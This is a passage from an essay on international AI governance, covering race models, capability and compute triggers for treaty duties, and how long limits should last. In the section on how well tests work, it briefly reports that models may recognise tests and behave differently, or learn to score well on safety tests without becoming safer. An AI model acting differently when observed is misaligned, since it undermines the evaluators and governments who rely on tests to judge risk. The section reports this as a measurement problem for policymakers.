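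*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they consider catastrophe bad enough compared with the value of winning, and both race if they value winning enough. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower tries to overtake it.

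In this model, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because a state that races can't be sure of winning anything. But uncertainty about where the danger begins hurts cooperation. Cooperation may therefore be harder to negotiate in 2026, because rapid progress makes superintelligence seem more achievable without necessarily showing where the danger begins.

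*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model of a race to AGI, the severity of a disaster has no effect on when a player deploys, because one player's waiting does not make disaster less likely. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting preserves the peace, so the prospect of a worse war makes a first strike less attractive. The two AI models differ mainly on whether a state's own restraint reduces the risk. Restraint hardly reduces it if a rival would build the same system a month later anyway. An agreement that stopped both states would again give each a reason to consider how severe a disaster would be.

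A race can happen even if everybody knows where the danger begins. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can see a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research advances. Capabilities above it create a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. How the firms behave depends on four numbers:

- α, how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit
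- β, how strongly its rival's capability lowers it
- *g*, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed
- λ, a measure of the risk they face if they race

If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, they can, and racing regardless of circumstances is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half the firms' top speed, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research rises to nine-tenths of top speed, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller risk is enough to make restraint worthwhile.

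Fudenberg and Koh think these results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, locating the danger point would help but wouldn't guarantee cooperation, because states might decide that the gains from crossing it were worth a small risk. Faster safety research would make restraint easier to sustain, and governments could fund it without agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, finds that making a technology safer can encourage competitors to take more risks with it, which can cancel out the improvement.

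### Revealing capabilities to a rival

If states can't find out where the danger begins, they could still find out how far their rivals have got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this knowledge can calm a race or make it worse.

In the model, two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each starts with a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety takes resources away from the race, so a state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that affects both. Losing to a rival that succeeds is better than disaster, but how much better depends on the enmity between the two states.

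State 1's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*m*(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>), where *k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub> is its performance lead and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, so luck matters far more than effort. If *m* is 50, the same lead gives a 99% chance, so a state has a strong incentive to sacrifice some safety for a little more speed.

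Suppose the states learn each other's capabilities. If one is far ahead, the leader can be careful because the follower has little hope of winning, but if they are close, both may cut corners. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.9 allows complete safety, a gap of 0.45 leaves a 50% chance of disaster and a gap of 0.09 leaves a 90% chance.

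Averaged over all possible gaps, openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is very decisive. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, openness stops being safer at *m* = 6. They also find that states are at least as safe if neither knows even its own capability, since a state that might be ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. The veil of uncertainty has a similar effect on negotiators.

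Their historical examples suggest that better information can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four, so better information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, was a public and undeniable demonstration that led the United States to speed up its own delayed programme and launch a satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because many other things influenced both races.

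For AI, the effect of openness depends partly on how soon governments expect AGI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress probably also think the race is decisive. A government that expects AGI in two years might therefore cut corners on learning that a rival is close, while one that expects it in 25 years might take the same news as a reason to be patient. A government with short timelines might well also think China is close behind the United States.

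Openness is more clearly useful once there is an agreement to enforce. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can develop new capabilities in secret before it deploys them. The longer these capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm that cheats can build before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can't sustain restraint if that delay is long. Letting outside evaluators see internal models would shorten it. Governments might therefore do better to agree on limits and openness together than to start with openness alone.

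### Warnings that help a competitor

In the climate experiments, the experimenters gave every player the same warning. Warnings about AI will often come from a company that is competing to develop it. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, points out that a company which proves it has found a dangerous capability may also reveal that its research is advanced. Defenders can then fix vulnerable software, but a competitor may speed up its own work.

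Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. This helped defenders, but it also revealed to other developers that such a model was possible. Ding acknowledges that public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

In Ding's model, the most advanced companies have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. Governments that rely on voluntary warnings would therefore hear less from the companies most likely to find something new. But if a company warns others only to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings still reduce the overall risk, because it wouldn't otherwise accept the disadvantage of giving them. A company that is paid to report, however, might give a warning that does more to speed up its rivals than to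 protect anyone.

Hurlstone and colleagues found that an early warning increased cooperation only when it was precise. An AI company could make its warning more precise by describing exactly what its model can do, but that would also tell its competitors more about what to build. This makes the early-warning results harder to apply to AI.

### Trade measures and standards

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators shouldn't rely on fear of catastrophe. They recommend changing the incentives so that each country wants to cooperate even if nobody knows where the threshold is. One method is to restrict trade with countries that don't join an agreement, as the Montreal Protocol did to protect the ozone layer. If a country would lose more from the trade restrictions than it would gain by staying out, it will want to join, provided it expects others to join too.

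In the poker-chip game, a fine could sustain cooperation with a much smaller penalty than the catastrophe would have to impose. When the threshold is between 100 and 200, a player who keeps the ten expensive chips gains €8 on average at the others' expense. Because everyone would know exactly what triggers it, a fine of slightly more than €8 for contributing fewer than 20 chips would make full cooperation worthwhile for each player, as long as the others cooperated. Without a fine, the catastrophe would have to cost each player €95 to have the same effect.

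The other method is a technical standard that becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it. Barrett and Dannenberg's example is MARPOL, a treaty that used standards to reduce the oil that tankers release into the sea. A similar approach might work for AI. If most large markets bought only models that had passed shared safety tests, developers everywhere would have a commercial reason to have their models tested. This would do little to stop a secret government project that didn't need customers.

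Trade measures can work without anyone knowing where the danger begins, but they have a similar weakness. The United States could offer chips to countries that accept limits and withhold them from countries that don't, but it would have to be willing to relax its existing controls on sales to China. The penalty would also have to outweigh what a government expects to gain by rejecting the limits. A government that expects AGI in 25 years would probably care a great deal about losing access to foreign markets in the meantime, but one that expects to win a decisive advantage within two years might accept almost any tariff.

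## Can measured capabilities replace dates as the trigger for obligations?

Governments could leave the year out of a treaty and agree on what to do once an AI system reaches a stated level of ability. A government that expects this in 2029 and one that expects it in 2050 could sign the same treaty, and neither would have to do anything burdensome until it happened. The event that brings an obligation into force is called its trigger. AI companies and the European Union already use triggers, and several draft treaties rely on them. A treaty with a trigger doesn't need an arrival date, but it still depends on how well people can measure AI's abilities and how fast AI improves while they respond.

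### How a triggered duty works

Take a duty to secure any model that can attack a power grid without human help. It involves five steps:

1. Negotiators choose a threshold, such as success in half of all attempts against a simulated grid.
2. Testers measure each new model.
3. Somebody with the authority to do so decides that a model has crossed the threshold.
4. The developer stops training the model and protects it against theft.
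5. Inspectors check that the developer has done this.

Mengesha and colleagues, with climate negotiations in mind, point out that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block joint action. They also want states to settle who will act, and with what powers and resources, well before anyone crosses a threshold.

The steps also take time. Suppose testers examine models every three months and need a month to analyse the results, governments take two months to agree on what they mean, and the developer needs six months to improve its security. In the worst case, a model could have the dangerous ability for a year before it was protected against theft.

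### Tests, compute and incidents

The obvious trigger is a test of what a model can do, but negotiators could also use the model's training compute or an incident in which AI caused harm.

| Trigger | When the result is available | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | During or after training | Closest to the danger itself | Test methods are immature |
| Training compute | Before training starts | Easy to count | Only a rough guide to ability |
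| Incident | After something has gone wrong | Hard to dismiss | Comes late, and companies may hear of it first |

Most draft treaties use compute as the trigger for obligations, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025). Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, so outsiders have a fair chance of noticing a training run. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, but this is an observed pattern that may not always hold. Researchers also disagree about what to count. Some would include only the initial training, while others would add the compute used to refine a model afterwards and to run it. Scholefield and colleagues therefore treat compute as a first filter for identifying models that need closer examination.

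Incidents can persuade people whom no test result would move, but a duty triggered by an incident starts after the harm, and can start much later if nobody reports it. After the Medicare breach, for example, a duty triggered by the Australian government's discovery of the breach would have started three months late.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

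These are if-then commitments, promises to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. Mengesha and colleagues describe the tests behind such commitments as tripwires rather than forecasts, because they specify who must act and how without predicting when action will be needed. That probably helped companies with very different views of AI sign the same document.

It also helped that each company could write its own thresholds. The published ones differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed one. Companies can also revise them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Such revisions can be reasonable, since a threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, but few governments would sign a treaty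 that let a rival redefine its own obligations between reports.

### The European compute threshold

The EU's AI Act has a legally binding trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

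A developer whose model crosses the line can still argue that it is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can place the extra duties on a smaller model that it considers just as capable. The second power matters because some very capable models fall below the line. China's DeepSeek-R1, for example, took less than half the compute needed to cross it.

The Commission can also change the number without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

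An international agreement would have no Commission, so its parties would need to decide who may change the threshold and how often. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil in which the parties would meet at least once a year to review it. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold may need revision every couple of months, but few treaties change that quickly.

### A treaty with a conditional pause

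The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, first proposed its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. It would pause the development of a model only if government testing institutes judged its risks unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues set out a fuller version in 2025:

- The institutes choose a compute threshold and revise it as methods improve.
- They examine every model above it at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings.
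- If they find an unacceptable risk, governments must make sure that the developer pauses.
- Accredited auditors check the developer's security and management.
- Companies that rent out computing power find out who their customers are and report how much each one uses.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

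This treaty uses compute to select which models the institutes examine, and the institutes then decide what happens next, so they could respond to a danger that no negotiator had foreseen. But "unacceptable" has no agreed meaning. An official who expects slow progress would probably be less alarmed by the same test results than one who expects AGI in two years, so officials at the institutes could end up repeating the argument about timing.

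National loyalties could make this worse. For security reasons, an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, and other countries would then have to trust its verdict. The United States, for example, would have to trust a Chinese institute's assessment of a Chinese model, and vice versa.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei (2026) has proposed a trigger based on improvement instead of danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and thresholds above which a company could not train or deploy a more capable model without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei nonetheless opposes a pause in AI development.

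Under the speed limit, a company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

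A government that expects transformative AI to be a long way off could accept this rule fairly easily. If AI progress stalled for ten years, no company would have a much better model, so the rule would not make anyone wait.

People disagree about how much the wait would achieve, and the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks it would achieve far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that humans can no longer stop. If nothing happened during each wait, waiting 14 days per generation would gain 84 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months.

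Lifland estimates a much shorter delay from the longer wait. If the wait starts in January 2027, his model's median result is that the full automation of AI research comes about two months later. The automation of nearly all white-collar work would come 3.5 to 5 months later. Much of the difference from Häggström's arithmetic is probably because companies could continue their research during the wait, though more slowly, using their previous model. If AI's capability doubled every four months, a three-month-old model would be about 60% as capable as the newest.

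Even Lifland's estimate is generous, as he says, because it applies the wait to every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only significant improvements, so a company could divide a large advance into several small ones and never wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

They would also need a way to detect cheating. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every such rule requires companies to report how they use their compute and auditors to check the reports. Without audited reports, a company could run its new model on unmonitored chips to do research.

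### When different forecasts help

Disagreement about timing can make it easier for governments to agree on a duty that takes effect only when AI reaches a measured capability. Governments that think this point is far off expect almost no burden from the duty, and those that think it is near consider the duty valuable.

In this example, each government gives up 100 units if a duty applies, and gains 150 units in return only if AI reaches the threshold during the treaty's term. The table shows each government's expected gain or loss.

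| | Government that puts the chance of the trigger at 5% | Government that puts it at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from signature | −92.5 | +5 |
| Duty applies only after the trigger | +2.5 | +35 |

Both governments would accept the duty with a trigger, but only the one that expects rapid progress would accept it from the day of signing. A sceptical government might also think the danger is imaginary and so see no value in the duty at any time. Its expected loss would then be only five units, which the other government could offset by offering something the sceptic wanted, such as better access to a market.

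This bargain is weakest when the trigger is met. The sceptical government signed because it thought the duty would almost certainly never apply, and now it faces the full cost of 100 units. If it still doesn't believe in the danger, it has good reason to insist that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, and a vague threshold would make that easy. The treaty should therefore settle who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold before anyone knows whom the decision will hurt.

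A government that expects to cross the threshold first and win would be harder to persuade. Suppose the government that puts the chance of the trigger at 70% also expects a prize worth 200 units from going further than its rivals. The triggered duty would take away that prize, turning the government's expected gain of 35 units into an expected loss of 105. The US government, whose stated aim is to have the most powerful AI in the world, might reason this way. A government that was behind would be much more willing to accept the duty, since it would stop the leader first.

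Negotiators could make the obligations bind every country once any one of them crosses the threshold. The leader would then know that its rivals had to stop too and that it would keep its lead. But it would still give up what it hoped to gain by winning, and a follower that had thought the trigger was decades away could find itself stuck in second place within a year or two. This version would appeal mainly to a leader that feared the danger more than it wanted to win.

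### Growth during the response

A triggered duty also relies on an assumption about how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *r* months, capability grows by a factor of 2<sup>*r*/*d*</sup> before the response is complete. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold (2<sup>3</sup>) during the year-long response in the power-grid example.

The table compares that pace with a slower one reported by Sarma and colleagues, in which the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months.

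| Time from crossing the threshold to completing the response | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times |

An AI that can do tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous, and might be no more dangerous at all. But the formula can also understate the problem, because AI improves unevenly. In spring 2026 a single new model roughly doubled the best published result for task length in under three weeks. Two such models could take AI from well below a threshold to well above it between rounds of tests.

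Governments can allow for this growth by setting the threshold lower, but they have to agree on how much lower. Suppose they think AI becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and they need a year to respond. They need a trigger at 20 hours if capability doubles every four months, while 49 hours is low enough if it doubles every seven months.

The wrong trigger could make the duty begin too early or too late. With a trigger at 20 hours and the slower pace, it would begin 21 months before the danger, nine months earlier than necessary. With a trigger at 49 hours and the faster pace, it would begin only about seven months before the danger, and the response would be five months late. A cautious government would choose 20 hours, but one that doubted the danger would object to nine months of restrictions it thought pointless. The two governments would be arguing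 about the speed of progress instead of the date of AGI, probably for much the same reasons.

### Compute thresholds that lose their meaning

A compute threshold has a similar problem. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP became law in August 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then by December 2026 it would be about one-thirteenth of what it was when the threshold became law. To keep covering models of the same ability, the Commission would have had to cut the threshold to about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by then. The estimate that Ho and colleagues cite gives a similar result.

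The most capable models will still exceed the threshold as long as leading companies keep using more compute. The models that fall below it are cheaper to train and can do what the most capable models could do two or three years earlier. This doesn't matter much if those abilities were harmless, but help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a cheaper model.

At the threefold rate, an annual review like the one in Miotti and Wasil's draft would let a threshold drift by a factor of three between reviews. Revising the threshold every two months, in line with Heim and Koessler's suggestion, would limit the drift to about 20%. The three to six months Europe allows for objections would alone permit a drift of 30% to 70%.

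An agreement that forbids training above a fixed amount of compute needs an even larger margin, because it fails once developers can reach the dangerous capability without exceeding the cap. If training methods improved threefold each year, a cap meant to last five years without revision would have to start 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times below the compute that the capability required at the time. If they improved only twofold each year, 32 times would be enough. Negotiators would have to guess both the compute required and the rate of improvement.

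Existing guesses at the right threshold vary widely. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in proposals for international agreements, although these don't all trigger the same duties. At the threefold annual rate, better methods would take more than eight years to close a gap of that size, so people who agreed to leave out dates could still be that far apart on where to set the threshold.

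### How well tests work now

Capability tests avoid this drift because they measure what a model can do, however it was made. But small changes in how testers word a task can change a model's score significantly, and no set of tests can cover every way AI might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests for the government, has said that the tests can't certify a system as safe.

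Tests also stop measuring improvement once models score nearly full marks, as they now do on FrontierMath. If a treaty named a particular test as its trigger, its parties would need to replace the test every year or two and renegotiate the threshold each time.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more common, and Anthropic lists the possibility that its models do this more than it believes among the limitations of its risk assessment. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on safety tests. Cotra thinks nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, yet the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would ask institutes to judge this.

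Two outside reviews of Anthropic's August report, both by the testing group METR, show what this means in practice. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. They also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

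When a model is judged safe because it isn't very capable, that judgment doesn't carry over to a more capable successor. If capability doubles every four months, the assessment has to be repeated often.

The terms of the review would not satisfy a rival government either. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic had the right to remove passages or stop publication. It removed nothing, and the conclusions didn't change. But officials in Beijing would have to take that on trust, as officials in Washington would with a review of a Chinese company.

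The other review had much better access, including to unpublished Anthropic data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research too much. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

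Those two findings are compatible, because a developer ought to cross an early warning threshold while the risk is still low. The uncertainty is more worrying. Even METR's reviewers, who had unusually good access, could say only that a crossing was plausible, and METR published their review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date in question. If capability doubled every four months, it would have grown by about 90% in those 16 weeks. An international body would also have had to persuade the governments involved.

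### Early thresholds and graded duties

Measurement errors do less damage if the threshold is well below the danger point. Nobody knows where that point is, and most groups in the poker-chip experiment failed under that kind of uncertainty. But a treaty can use a known threshold instead if there is a penalty for crossing it.

Early thresholds will produce false alarms, and governments may stop responding to alarms as a result. Graded duties reduce this problem. Crossing a low threshold could require more frequent tests and better security, which are a small burden if the alarm proves false, while only a higher threshold would stop development. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge grades its limits in a similar way. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

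Critics of triggers think that even an early one encourages people to put off the hard part. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares planning to stop at the threshold to driving towards a cliff, braking near the edge and hoping the brakes work as well as expected. Other governments also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, while a company or country that makes a real sacrifice today shows that it is serious. A pause that begins without warning may leave too little time to negotiate with others.

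Westover also points out that a company can cause harm without building a dangerous model. If its security is poor, thieves could steal its research methods and use them to build one elsewhere, even though the company never crossed a threshold. A company that would have to stop after a bad test result also has a reason to run fewer tests.

Graded duties solve part of this problem. If a treaty's lowest threshold covers models that already exist, its parties take on a small burden as soon as they sign, and they get some practice at measuring and inspecting. Improving security before any threshold is crossed would also deal with theft. But a government's willingness to accept a small burden is weak evidence that it will accept a large one later.

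### Duties that apply unless safety is shown

Someone also has to bear the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before they restrict it. According to Scholefield and colleagues, he points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He therefore suggests tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether beginners do better with the model's help. Such a trial would produce much better evidence, but it could take months, and AI would keep improving in the meantime.

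Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers provide evidence that a model is safe. The restriction would apply until they succeeded. This is normal in other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Some AI companies took a similar approach in 2025, when they added safeguards after inconclusive tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons.

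When developers bear the burden of proof, the response time matters much less because the restriction is already in force when a dangerous model appears. It matters more how soon researchers learn to show that a model is safe. If they learned within a year, the rule would be a short delay, but if they needed 20 years, it would amount to a ban on all the models it covered, including many harmless ones.

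Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed for approval, so dangerous models might be officially certified. Westover also accepts that development could instead be paused for so long that an adversary overtakes. Both outcomes would result from the lack of an agreed standard, so it is hard to say which is more likely. Much would depend on whether the auditors' own government wanted the model to pass.

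Another option is to avoid judging models altogether. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. They estimate very roughly that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, compared with the two months that Lifland expects from Amodei's wait. Auditors would check how companies used their chips, which is probably easier than deciding whether a model is dangerous. But the cap has no trigger, so it would restrict companies from its first day. A government that expects AGI in 2050 would have to accept these restrictions more than 20 years before it thought they were needed.

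## How long should limits on AI last, and how should they end?

A government that expects AGI in 2050 might accept limits on AI today if it knew when they would end, while one that expects AGI in 2029 would worry more about them ending too soon. Earlier negotiators had to set the length of treaties on warships, nuclear weapons and seabed mining without knowing how the technology would develop, and some guessed badly.

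### Why states sign for a fixed term

States that don't know how an agreement will turn out often limit how long it lasts. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of 234 international agreements. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of her 2016 book, the typical agreement has a fixed term. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones had one. Her earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that fixed terms were more common when states faced more uncertainty or disliked risk more.

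In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos models why states agree to fixed terms. States may know that an agreement will benefit them overall but not which of them will gain most. If it is permanent, the unlucky ones are stuck with a bad bargain. With a fixed term, they can see how it works and then renegotiate. Koremenos thinks that when uncertainty is very high, states often won't sign without a fixed term.

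Renegotiation is less useful if the parties can't learn much from experience. Koremenos calls the main obstacle "noise", meaning that outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Limits on AI would have a similar problem. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that AI is close to becoming dangerous. If it is, the official expects a 95% chance of five quiet years under the limits, and if it isn't, five quiet years are certain. After five quiet years, the official should still put the chance that AI is close to becoming dangerous at 49%. Governments with different forecasts would therefore still disagree when the term ended, unless they had learned something from another source, such as safety research.

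### Warships and nuclear weapons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and number of large warships. It was set to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone with two years' notice. The parties expected technology to change, so they agreed to hold a conference after eight years to consider whether new inventions required new limits. But the treaty capped the size of each cruiser without capping how many a navy could have, and navies soon competed to build cruisers. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

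The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 with a first term of 25 years. According to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, the first American and Soviet drafts had no end date. America's European allies objected because they couldn't predict what nuclear technology would become, and feared for their industries and security. An Italian delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst. Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. Italy proposed a renewable term, with any state free to leave the treaty when the term ended, but the Soviet Union didn't want leaving to be that easy.

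Mohamed Shaker, who wrote a history of the negotiations, thought negotiators chose 25 years because the nuclear era was barely that old, so the final figure doesn't seem to have come from a forecast.

When the initial term of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended, a conference had to decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Letting it end was not an option, and Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* disputed claims that it would expire automatically in 1995. That year the parties made it permanent. The United States' European allies had dropped their objections by then, partly because it had given them military support. The main critics were now non-aligned countries, which thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm.

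A 25-year AI treaty signed in 2027 would last until 2052, two years after the LEAP experts' median date for AGI. The fixed end date would reassure states that don't want to be bound permanently. But AI changes so quickly that the parties would need to adjust the limits many times before then.

A state that signed a treaty without an exit clause would find it hard to leave just because its forecast was wrong. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties didn't foresee the change and it radically transforms their obligations. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) notes that international law construes such claims narrowly. Finke thinks the claim most likely to succeed would be that a country outside an AI agreement had gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But a member would struggle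 to call this unforeseen if the negotiators had discussed it, so a treaty that acknowledged uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive might be harder to leave on these grounds.

### Limits that parties can adjust

The ozone treaties coped much better with a wrong forecast. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research and cooperation but didn't restrict any chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added restrictions two years later, initially requiring rich countries to cut their use of the main ozone-destroying gases to half of 1986 levels by 1998. In 1990 the parties decided to phase these gases out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

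They could do this quickly because the protocol has a special procedure for adjustments. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. The parties then try to reach consensus on any changes, and can vote if they fail. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which countries have to ratify.

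The protocol sets many dates, but it has survived errors about timing because the parties can change those dates. For AI, this flexibility may be more useful than leaving dates out. A treaty could set compute caps for 2027 and 2029 and let its parties revise both. But the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto over changes, which would let either block adjustments the other considered urgent.

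Finke also thinks AI moves too fast for negotiators to begin with a framework that restricts nothing. The ozone layer was thinning slowly and at a roughly steady rate, so two years without limits did little harm. Finke would set limits on AI first and let the parties work out later how to loosen them.

### The seabed mines that didn't open

Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set rules for mining the deep seabed, where lumps of rock contain nickel and other metals. Several of its clauses depended on when mining began instead of on a calendar date:

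- Article 151 limited production during an interim period that began five years before the year of the first planned commercial production and lasted at most 25 years.
- Article 155 called for a conference to review the system 15 years after the year in which commercial production began.
- Contracts had to include a duty to transfer technology to the Enterprise, an international mining company, until ten years after the Enterprise started commercial production.

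The review would have been due in 2005 if mining had begun in 1990, and in 2055 if it had begun in 2040, so the negotiators could schedule it without predicting when mining would start.

But they had designed the rest of the system for an industry they expected to start soon. States had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. The production limit let seabed mines supply a share of the growth in nickel demand, which was counted as at least 3% a year even if demand was actually growing more slowly. By the early 1990s nobody had begun commercial mining. The United States and other industrial countries had refused to join, partly because of these rules.

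In July 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect, governments adopted a separate agreement that reworked Part XI. They dropped the production limits, the compulsory transfer of technology and the duty to finance the first mine. New institutions would grow only as needed. They also removed the conference due 15 years after mining began, and allowed the International Seabed Authority's assembly to review the system at any time if its council recommended it.

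The reworking of Part XI shows a risk for AI agreements that rely on triggers. A clause can remain untriggered indefinitely, but people still have to pay for the institutions around it and persuade legislatures to accept the burdens. An AI treaty that scheduled its only major review for five years after the arrival of AGI could go decades without one, unless it also set a latest date for the review.

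### A treaty without an end date

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no fixed term. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The draft caps training compute and also limits how many AI chips anyone may keep together outside monitored sites. The limit is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

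At full speed, 16 of these chips would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, above which a training run needs approval, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, above which training is illegal. A cheat would therefore have to gather more chips, which other countries might notice, or wait a long time. States would have 120 days from the treaty's start to move larger clusters into declared sites. Because developers have already released powerful models that anyone can download, the draft also caps further training of existing models at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

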